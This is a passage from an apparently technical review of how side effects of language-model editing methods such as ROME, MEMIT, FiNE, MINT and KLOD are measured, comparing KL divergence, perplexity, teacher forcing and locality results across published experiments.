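KL = sum over all tokens v of P(v) × ln(P(v) / P*(v))

Two invented prompts show why it belongs next to a count of changed top-ranked tokens:

| | Token A | Token B | All others | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, before | 90% | 5% | 5% | |
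| Prompt 1, after | 36% | 34% | 30% | 0.64 |
| Prompt 2, before | 30.1% | 29.9% | 40% | |
| Prompt 2, after | 29.9% | 30.1% | 40% | 0.00001 |

On the first prompt, A still ranks first, so greedy decoding picks the same next token, and counting changes in the top-ranked token would show no side effect. But A's lead over B has fallen from 2.9 nats to 0.06, and another small edit or a slight rewording of the prompt could put B first. With sampling, the chance of drawing a token other than A has already risen from 10% to 64%. On the second prompt, the probabilities have barely changed, but a different token now ranks first, so the greedy output changes.

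*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) introduced KL divergence on CounterFact's neighboring prompts because the neighborhood score compares only two tokens. In the paper's example, editing GPT-2 medium to place the Louvre in Rome also raised the logit of "Vatican", which a comparison of "Paris" with "Rome" can't detect.

They also made the prompts harder by putting the edited statement in front of each one. After the Louvre edit, mentioning the museum led the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome", a problem they call "loud facts". Attention probably carried ROME's change forward from "Louvre". On ordinary neighboring prompts, ROME lowered GPT-J's neighborhood score from 0.83 to 0.79. With the statement in front, it lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.33. The added statement makes the prompts somewhat harder for any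 model, so the edited model has to be compared with the unedited one on the same prompts.

Their KL values are around 0.00001, while those of Liu and colleagues are around 0.5. The smaller values may come from averaging over the vocabulary instead of summing, so it isn't safe to compare KL figures across papers without checking how each was calculated.

The formula also gives a fairly low value when a patch raises its target token's probability on unrelated text. It weights each token by its old probability, so a token that rises from one in a million to 10% adds almost nothing itself. The KL is about 0.11, nearly all of it from the small losses of the other tokens. Swapping P and P* would give about 1.06, so the direction of the formula matters here.

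On the edited prompt, ordinary KL divergence counts both the intended change to the target token and the damage to other tokens' probabilities. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) separates the two by leaving out the target token and rescaling the other probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose an edit takes the target from 2% to 40% by raising only its logit. The ordinary KL is 0.42, but the KL without the target is zero because the other tokens keep their proportions. Neuron edits can rarely preserve these proportions exactly, since most write directions raise or lower many tokens' logits together.

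The difference can be large in real models. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, the UltraEdit method and the team's own method had moved the distribution at the answer tokens about equally far, with ordinary KLs of 4.96 and 4.94. With the target left out, UltraEdit's KL was 4.65 and the team's was 0.15, because the team's method had moved the distribution mainly toward the target.

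Jeong and colleagues also measure KL at the positions inside the prompt. A patch acts at every position where its neuron fires, so it can change predictions there too, and a test that covers only the answer can't detect those changes. They matter even though the prompt is already written, because the model would make the same altered predictions if it had to write that text itself.

### Perplexity and general benchmarks

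Perplexity on ordinary text covers far more contexts than any set of test prompts. It is *e* raised to the average loss, where the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Damage to a super weight would show up immediately, but rare damage barely changes perplexity. If an edit adds 5 nats of loss at one position in a thousand, the average loss rises by 0.005 and perplexity by half a percent, yet the model is wrong when someone asks about the affected topic. Improvements elsewhere can also hide damage, because perplexity depends only on the average loss.

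General benchmarks test whether the model can still do useful work. Jeong and colleagues average five of them, covering school mathematics, exam questions, factual questions, the sentiment of film reviews, and translation. After UltraEdit's 3,000 edits, this average fell only from 62.1 to 60.8, but the model kept just 6.4% of its earlier predictions on CounterFact's unrelated prompts. A benchmark drop is good evidence of serious harm, but a model's score can stay steady even when its predictions about facts close to an edit have changed.

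### Supplied tokens and free generation

When an answer is longer than one token, one mistake can cause the next. Teacher forcing prevents this, but in free generation the model continues from its own output, mistakes included. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives this as one reason edits often pass tests that use teacher forcing but do much worse in free generation, which it treats as a core measure.

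Suppose an edit should change a person's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but it fails completely. If each word is one token, the model still scores 75% under teacher forcing, because it gets the first word wrong but is then given "Massachusetts" and predicts the other three words correctly. In free generation, it writes the old answer. Longer answers widen the gap. If a model predicts each of ten tokens correctly 90% of the time, and errors are independent, it scores 90% under teacher forcing but generates the whole answer correctly only 35% of the time.

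Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such choices had inflated earlier results. They tested six editing methods on everyday questions that the models had originally answered wrong, making one edit at a time and restoring the original weights after each. The average success rate across three models was 95.6% under the customary test but 38.9% under a realistic one. Success also fell on the older ZsRE and CounterFact questions, from about 96% to 43.8% and 55.7% respectively, so the new questions weren't the main cause of the drop.

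The customary test used only the question from the edit as its prompt, supplied the correct earlier tokens, cut the output off at the length of the right answer, and gave credit for partial matches. The realistic test added task instructions, let the model write until it stopped by itself, and had another model judge the result. Yang and colleagues found that supplying the tokens and cutting off the output caused most of the inflation in the customary test's scores. Some edited models gave the right answer and then continued with false or irrelevant text, which the cut-off hid.

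The 38.9% average somewhat understates how well methods that rewrite weights did, because it includes GRACE and WISE, which rely on added memory modules and did worst of the six. In Llama 2 7B Chat, where the average was 38.5%, the other four averaged 52%. That is still far below the 96% that readers of earlier papers would have expected.

These results concern whether edits succeed, but the same flaws affect tests of locality. If an edit corrupts the first token of an unrelated answer, teacher forcing supplies the right token, and the rest of the answer may look unharmed. If the edit makes the model ramble after a correct answer, the cut-off removes the extra text. Comparing complete, freely generated answers from the original and edited models would catch either problem. Under greedy decoding, though, it would still miss cases where the top-ranked token's lead has shrunk but the token still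 ranks first.

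## Side effects found in experiments

MINT usually rewrites only one neuron, but one rewritten neuron can change many other predictions. Gu and colleagues measured this on their 450-item benchmark. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in how often a repair's target ranked first, on related prompts and then on unrelated ones:

| Method | CodeGen-2B | StarCoder2-3B | CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
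| MINT | 67.5 / 15.6 | 47.6 / 5.8 | 27.3 / 5.3 |
| Toward the target only | 53.3 / 20.0 | 40.7 / 12.6 | 20.3 / 6.2 |
| No coefficient | 89.2 / 35.3 | 76.2 / 18.0 | 43.8 / 9.6 |
| Neurons chosen by activation | 55.6 / 18.3 | 61.6 / 12.1 | 30.6 / 7.8 |
| No simulation | 66.4 / 15.8 | 19.7 / 2.1 | 4.0 / 0.0 |
| Random neurons | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

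In CodeGen, MINT's repairs also made the target token the top prediction on about one in six unrelated prompts. For example, after a repair that installs `<=`, the model might also write `<=` where it used to write `return`. Even the smaller effect in the other two models, five or six percentage points, is hard to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' description of MINT as working "without causing side effects".

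The damage was probably uneven across prompts. On unrelated prompts in CodeGen, the target's gap to first place changed by 0.040 on average, but the root mean square change was 0.113. This would happen if the gap changed by 0.32 on about one prompt in eight and did not change on the rest. The ratio of the root mean square to the average was similar in the other two models.

Dropping the coefficient makes the patch overshoot. In StarCoder2, this raised the gain on related prompts by 60% but tripled the increase on unrelated ones.

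Editing random neurons and using the knowledge-neuron method both had almost no effect on unrelated prompts. The random neurons were probably almost inactive on those prompts. The knowledge-neuron method failed every time, so its edits were always rolled back, which guarantees a perfect locality score.

Counting how often targets rank first can also miss changes. In CodeLlama, the version without simulated patches didn't put its targets first any more often on unrelated prompts, but it moved their gaps by an average of 0.054, compared with 0.044 for MINT.

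### ASTRA on held-out problems

To measure ASTRA's side effects, Gu and colleagues used HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python problems. They repaired each model on 132 of the problems, one at a time, and after every repair tested it on the other 32 with teacher forcing. The table gives the average change in the share of correct tokens, in percentage points, followed by the percentage change in BLEU, which measures how many short token sequences match the reference solution:

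| Method | MiniCPM5-1B | OpenCoder-8B | OxCoder-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | −3.26 / −10.77 | −0.36 / −1.42 | −0.44 / −4.83 |
| STAR | −0.20 / −1.66 | +0.43 / +0.16 | +0.62 / −1.59 |
| LowRank | +0.54 / −0.15 | +0.61 / +0.09 | +0.29 / −2.37 |
| ASTRA | −0.69 / −4.11 | +0.45 / −0.14 | +0.81 / −2.03 |

ASTRA's losses were small in the two larger models and similar to those of STAR and LowRank. In the 1-billion-parameter model, its BLEU loss was about two and a half times STAR's. AlphaEdit did more damage than ASTRA in all three models, although it had fixed far fewer programs in the main comparison. LowRank's good result in the smallest model is less impressive because it had barely repaired that model's Python programs.

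Gu and colleagues suggest that ASTRA did more harm in the small model because the same number of edited neurons is a larger share of that model's neurons. They rule out patch size as the cause, because the patches in the small model were not longer than those in the larger models, relative to the original write vectors. ASTRA's settings were tuned on the larger models, which may also have put the small one at a disadvantage.

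Several of the changes are improvements, probably because the held-out problems are related to the repaired ones. All of them are short Python exercises with solutions in a similar style, so learning one solution can help with the others and hide some of the damage. Unlike the repairs in the main comparison, these didn't teach the models new library functions, so the test doesn't show whether learning a new function damages calls to similar functions.

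### Making emoticons end in "o"

A hand edit in a much smaller model shows how well a precise change can work when the function of the edited part is already known. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into about 10,000 simple parts. Each is a rank-1 matrix, which measures the input along one direction and writes its output along another. They found several parts of an MLP output matrix that were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They picked one and made it write the output direction of the token "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o".

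This part takes a weighted combination of all the layer's activations and extends across every column of the output matrix, whereas a neuron's write vector is a single column. The edit therefore moves the write vectors of all the layer's neurons along the same line, by different amounts. It is very broad in the number of neurons it changes, but its effects nearly cancel out wherever the weighted combination is close to zero.

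Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original model both on the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and on all text where the part had no important role. For comparison, they trained low-rank edits of the same matrix to predict "o", with a penalty for changing the predictions on surrounding tokens.

Low-rank edits trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding tokens less than the hand edit did, but they didn't disturb the rest of the text any less. The penalty in those runs covered only about 400 tokens, so it isn't surprising that it protected the rest of the text less well. With 947 examples, the low-rank edits disturbed both less than the hand edit did.

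Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated parts. They also used the first write direction they tried. The model has one more layer after the edited one, and a direction that disturbed that layer less might have reduced the side effects.

### Editing neurons or whole layers

Factual editing allows a more direct comparison between editing a few neurons and editing a whole layer's output matrix. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a neuron-editing method called FiNE. It scores each neuron by its direct contribution to the old answer's logit and selects the highest-scoring neurons for each token of that answer. It then uses gradient descent to find a vector to add to each selected neuron's write vector. The loss rewards the new answer and penalizes repeating that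 answer or changing predictions within the prompt.

FiNE changes about 20 neurons per fact, or 80,000 to 97,000 weights. ROME changes 45 to 67 million. Pan and colleagues tested single edits on WikiData facts by asking about other attributes of the same subject. The table gives the percentage of top-ranked predictions that stayed the same (PMET is a variant of MEMIT):

| Model | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | FiNE |
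|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 53.2 | 47.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.1 | 45.0 | 64.5 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9 | 39.5 | 60.6 | 90.5 |

FiNE installed the new answer at least 99.8% of the time, so weaker edits don't explain the difference. In one example, the team changed the actress Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher. Llama 2 gave her birthplace as a town in the Czech Republic after ROME's edit, but still answered Seattle after FiNE's.

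This test puts ROME at a particular disadvantage. ROME attaches its edit to the subject's last token, and fewer than 1% of the questions used a different subject, so the edit was active on nearly all of them. On CounterFact's neighboring prompts, which ask about other subjects, ROME had lowered GPT-J's score only slightly, so the large gap between the methods may not hold for other kinds of unrelated prompts.

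FiNE also made the models more repetitive. In GPT-J, a score for the variety of two- and three-word sequences fell from 612 to 546 after FiNE and to 600 after ROME. Pan and colleagues had excluded the last few layers from editing to limit this problem. When they allowed edits there, the score fell to 451, and locality fell by 6 to 17 points across the three models. ASTRA nearly always edits the last three layers, which is a reason to check its repaired models for repetition.

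The knowledge-neuron method again looked harmless because it changed little. In GPT-J, it left 80.2% of the other predictions unchanged, but it gave the new answer only 18.1% of the time, less often than the unedited model (21.5%). Pan and colleagues therefore marked its locality score as invalid.

A second neuron method performed less well against whole-layer editing. In *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons* (AAAI conference, 2025), Zhou, Wei and colleagues added noise to a whole prompt, then restored one neuron's original activation at a time. They selected the 1% of neurons whose restoration most raised the probability of the right answer. Facts with the same relation, such as a person's mother tongue, often shared these neurons, so editing one fact risked changing the others.

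Their method, TNF-DA, trains only the selected neurons, changing their input weights as well as their write vectors. To protect the facts at risk, it also trains the model to keep its original predictions for other subjects with the same relation. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 2,000 facts that GPT2-XL already knew:

| Method | New answer given | New answer given on rephrasings | Neighboring facts kept |
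|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.8% | 70.0% | 30.7% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 90.0% | 20.9% | 62.4% |
| TNF-DA | 98.5% | 87.2% | 79.4% |
| ROME | 99.6% | 95.1% | 80.5% |
| MEMIT | 90.2% | 76.4% | 96.0% |

TNF-DA was much better than ordinary fine-tuning but slightly worse than ROME on every measure here. MEMIT, which changes entire output matrices in several layers, preserved more neighboring facts than any other method but installed fewer of the new ones. The neighboring facts in this test share the edited fact's relation but not its subject, which makes the test easier for ROME than FiNE's test is.

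The protective training data contributed a good deal to TNF-DA's result. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with randomly generated data without changing the choice of neurons, the method preserved 56.9% of neighboring facts instead of 79.4%.

### Training other predictions to stay put

Jeong and colleagues relied entirely on this kind of protection. Their method, KLOD, edits the whole output matrix of one MLP layer, so every neuron in layer 22 of Llama 3 8B Instruct can change. It raises each target token's probability only until it reaches 85%. It also penalizes changes to the relative probabilities of all other tokens at the answer positions, and changes to any prediction within the prompt.

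Jeong and colleagues compared KLOD with ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix, which only maximizes the target's probability. Both methods trained on 3,000 facts together, in shuffled batches. Edit success was at least 99.6% in every case, so the table gives only success on rephrasings and the percentage of unrelated predictions that stayed the same:

| Model and dataset | Ordinary: rephrasings / unrelated | KLOD: rephrasings / unrelated |
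|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | 55.8 / 1.9 | 47.4 / 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 55.2 / 8.1 | 68.1 / 29.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | 89.2 / 51.2 | 86.9 / 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 88.6 / 68.7 | 87.9 / 78.5 |

Protecting other predictions made a large difference, even though both methods could change the same neurons. In three of the four cases, it also made edits carry over to rephrasings less often. KLOD still changed more than half of the unrelated predictions on CounterFact.

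Most of the improvement came from the penalties. When Jeong and colleagues removed both and kept only the 85% limit, only 2.0% of Llama's unrelated CounterFact predictions stayed the same. Restoring the penalty within the prompt raised this to 9.2%, and restoring the one at the answer positions raised it to 41.3%. On ZsRE, the two penalties helped about equally.

The answer-position penalty also had to exclude the target token. Including it made the penalty oppose the edit, and locality fell from 41.3% to 32.9%. The penalty helped most on facts whose new answer had been very unlikely before the edit. CounterFact has more of these facts than ZsRE, which may partly explain why the penalty mattered more on CounterFact.

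### Many edits in a row

Side effects can build up when each edit starts from an already edited model. Gu and colleagues give a small example in which MINT edited StarCoder2-3B. The correct command was `sbatch --nodes={{3}} {{path/to/job.sh}}`, and the model got four tokens wrong. MINT repaired them in order, and every token was correct at its step. But when the model wrote the whole command again, it produced `path_to/job.sh`, with an underscore instead of the first slash.

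The model had predicted that slash correctly before the repairs and again while MINT was working through the command. The only later repair was the one that made "job" the top prediction, so that repair almost certainly broke the slash prediction. Gu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a limitation, and a series of repairs in another of their examples didn't cause this problem. But the case shows that even predictions within the same answer need to be tested again after the last repair.

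*Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Its method, NSE, picks the most active neurons in several layers until they account for a set share of the total activation, then calculates new write vectors much as MEMIT does. For each new fact, NSE calculates the desired layer output on the original model instead of the edited one, a step called weights rewinding. This keeps distortions from earlier edits out of the next edit's target.

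The table gives the neighborhood score in percent:

| | Llama 3 8B | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.5 | 78.5 | 83.1 |
| ROME | 49.4 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| MEMIT | 51.6 | 60.5 | 63.6 |
| NSE | 87.7 | 72.1 | 79.0 |
| NSE, all neurons in the layers | 87.7 | 73.1 | 79.1 |
| NSE, no rewinding | 76.6 | 61.7 | 74.0 |

ROME's scores near 50% are what a ruined model would get by guessing, since the measure compares only two answers. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues found that Llama 3's scores on general language tasks fell to zero after about 1,000 to 2,000 edits with ROME or MEMIT. With NSE, the scores stayed close to the unedited model's through 3,000 edits.

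"Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models" attributes part of NSE's success to editing only selected neurons, but its results don't support this for locality. The neighborhood score stayed the same or improved slightly when NSE could change every neuron in its layers. Rewinding mattered far more for locality, but it lowered Llama's success on rephrasings from 91.2% to 78.4%.

Restricting the neurons did appear to help in NMKE, which Liu, Sun and colleagues, in *Edit Less, Achieve More*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. NMKE scores a neuron by how much adding more of its output would raise the probability of the predicted token. It selects neurons that help on many prompts in a batch as well as those that help strongly on at least one, and applies AlphaEdit's update only to them. The table gives edit success followed by locality, both in percent, for ZsRE edits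 to Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Edits | AlphaEdit | NMKE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 / 97 | 93 / 95 |
| 100 | 99 / 86 | 95 / 86 |
| 500 | 96 / 71 | 96 / 82 |
| 1,000 | 93 / 58 | 95 / 77 |
| 1,500 | 62 / 14 | 94 / 74 |
| 2,000 | 32 / 6 | 94 / 71 |

For the first 100 edits, the restriction brought no benefit and slightly lowered edit success. After that, AlphaEdit deteriorated much faster than NMKE. By 1,500 edits, AlphaEdit could no longer solve any of the mathematics and programming problems in two standard benchmarks, while NMKE kept most of its ability to solve them.

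The size of the advantage probably depends on how one runs AlphaEdit. Jeong and colleagues applied it to the same model in batches of 100 and still measured 83.4% success and 36.1% locality after 3,000 ZsRE edits. Batch size may explain some of the difference, since Jiang and colleagues found that MEMIT got worse when they split the same 2,000 edits into smaller batches.

Liu and colleagues attribute NMKE's stability to leaving irrelevant neurons unchanged. The stability doesn't come from avoiding the model's most important neurons, because NMKE is designed to edit widely used neurons too. In Llama 2 7B, switching off ten neurons of this general kind, the ones that contributed most across several subjects, cut accuracy on college biology questions from 37.5% to 4.2%.

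Whole-layer training can also still work after many edits if it protects other predictions. When Jeong and colleagues increased the number of ZsRE edits from 3,000 to 150,000, the share of unrelated predictions that KLOD preserved fell from over 85% to about 60%. Ordinary fine-tuning preserved about 30% after 150,000 edits. KLOD's edit success rate was still around 90%.

### Fewer neurons or smaller changes?

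Editing fewer neurons does not necessarily cause less damage, because making the whole correction through one neuron requires a much longer patch.

Suppose the neurons' activations on unrelated text vary independently around zero, with a standard deviation half as large as their activation on the edited prompt. Editing one neuron then typically shifts predictions on unrelated text by 50% of the intended amount. Spreading the edit evenly over 100 neurons reduces this to 5%, because the random contributions mostly cancel. Editing a single neuron is better only if it is inactive on most text, in which case nearly all other predictions stay exactly the same.

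The best evidence for editing fewer neurons comes from a variant of FiNE that Pan and colleagues restricted to layer 5 of Llama 2 7B, the layer that ROME edits. FiNE kept 80.2% of the subject's other predictions, a measure called locality, compared with ROME's 49.1%, with nearly the same edit success. But the two methods also calculate their changes differently, so the number of neurons may not explain the whole gap. Locality also depended on the layer, rising to 95.4% when the team moved FiNE's edit to layer 25 with the same number of neurons per token. Increasing the number of neurons per token from 1 to 20 lowered locality only slightly.

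Two experiments kept the number of neurons fixed and replaced the chosen neurons with random ones. The table gives locality in percent, although the two methods used different tests:

| Method and model | Chosen neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| FiNE, GPT-J | 84.2 | 85.0 |
| FiNE, Llama 2 7B | 92.6 | 89.4 |
| FiNE, Llama 3 8B | 90.5 | 84.1 |
| TNF-DA, GPT2-XL | 79.4 | 32.1 |

With FiNE, editing random neurons preserved nearly as many other predictions as editing the chosen ones. Random selection hurt generalization more. When the prompt used another name for the subject, edits succeeded about 90% of the time with the chosen neurons and between 61% and 79% with random ones. In GPT-J, 14% of the random edits also failed, which makes random editing look better at preserving other predictions than it was.

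Editing only a small percentage of a model's neurons doesn't guarantee good locality. With TNF-DA, editing random neurons did about as badly as fine-tuning that wasn't limited to selected neurons. One per cent of GPT2-XL's neurons is about 3,000, far more than FiNE's 20. Zhou and colleagues also found that training random neurons took longer to teach the model the new answer, so their weights may have had to change more.

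There is some evidence that smaller changes cause fewer side effects. In all three models, MINT's unscaled patches had more side effects than its adjusted ones, although the neurons were chosen the same way. Raising KLOD's probability limit from 85% to almost 100% increased success on rephrasings from 47.4% to 62.4%, but reduced the share of unrelated predictions preserved from 44.8% to 19.5%. In both cases, some of the extra side effects came with a stronger edit that generalized better.

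The size of the change doesn't fully explain the side effects either. Gu and colleagues found larger side effects in their smallest model, even though its patches were no larger. KLOD's advantage came mostly from controlling which predictions the update could change. Limiting how far the update pushed the target did little on its own.

A clean test would vary only the number of edited neurons, keep the success rate on rephrasings and the total change in weights the same across methods, and measure the KL divergence on unrelated text. None of these experiments did that. The closest one compared NSE with and without neuron selection and found almost no difference in locality, but it didn't match the total change in weights, and it measured locality only by the neighborhood score.
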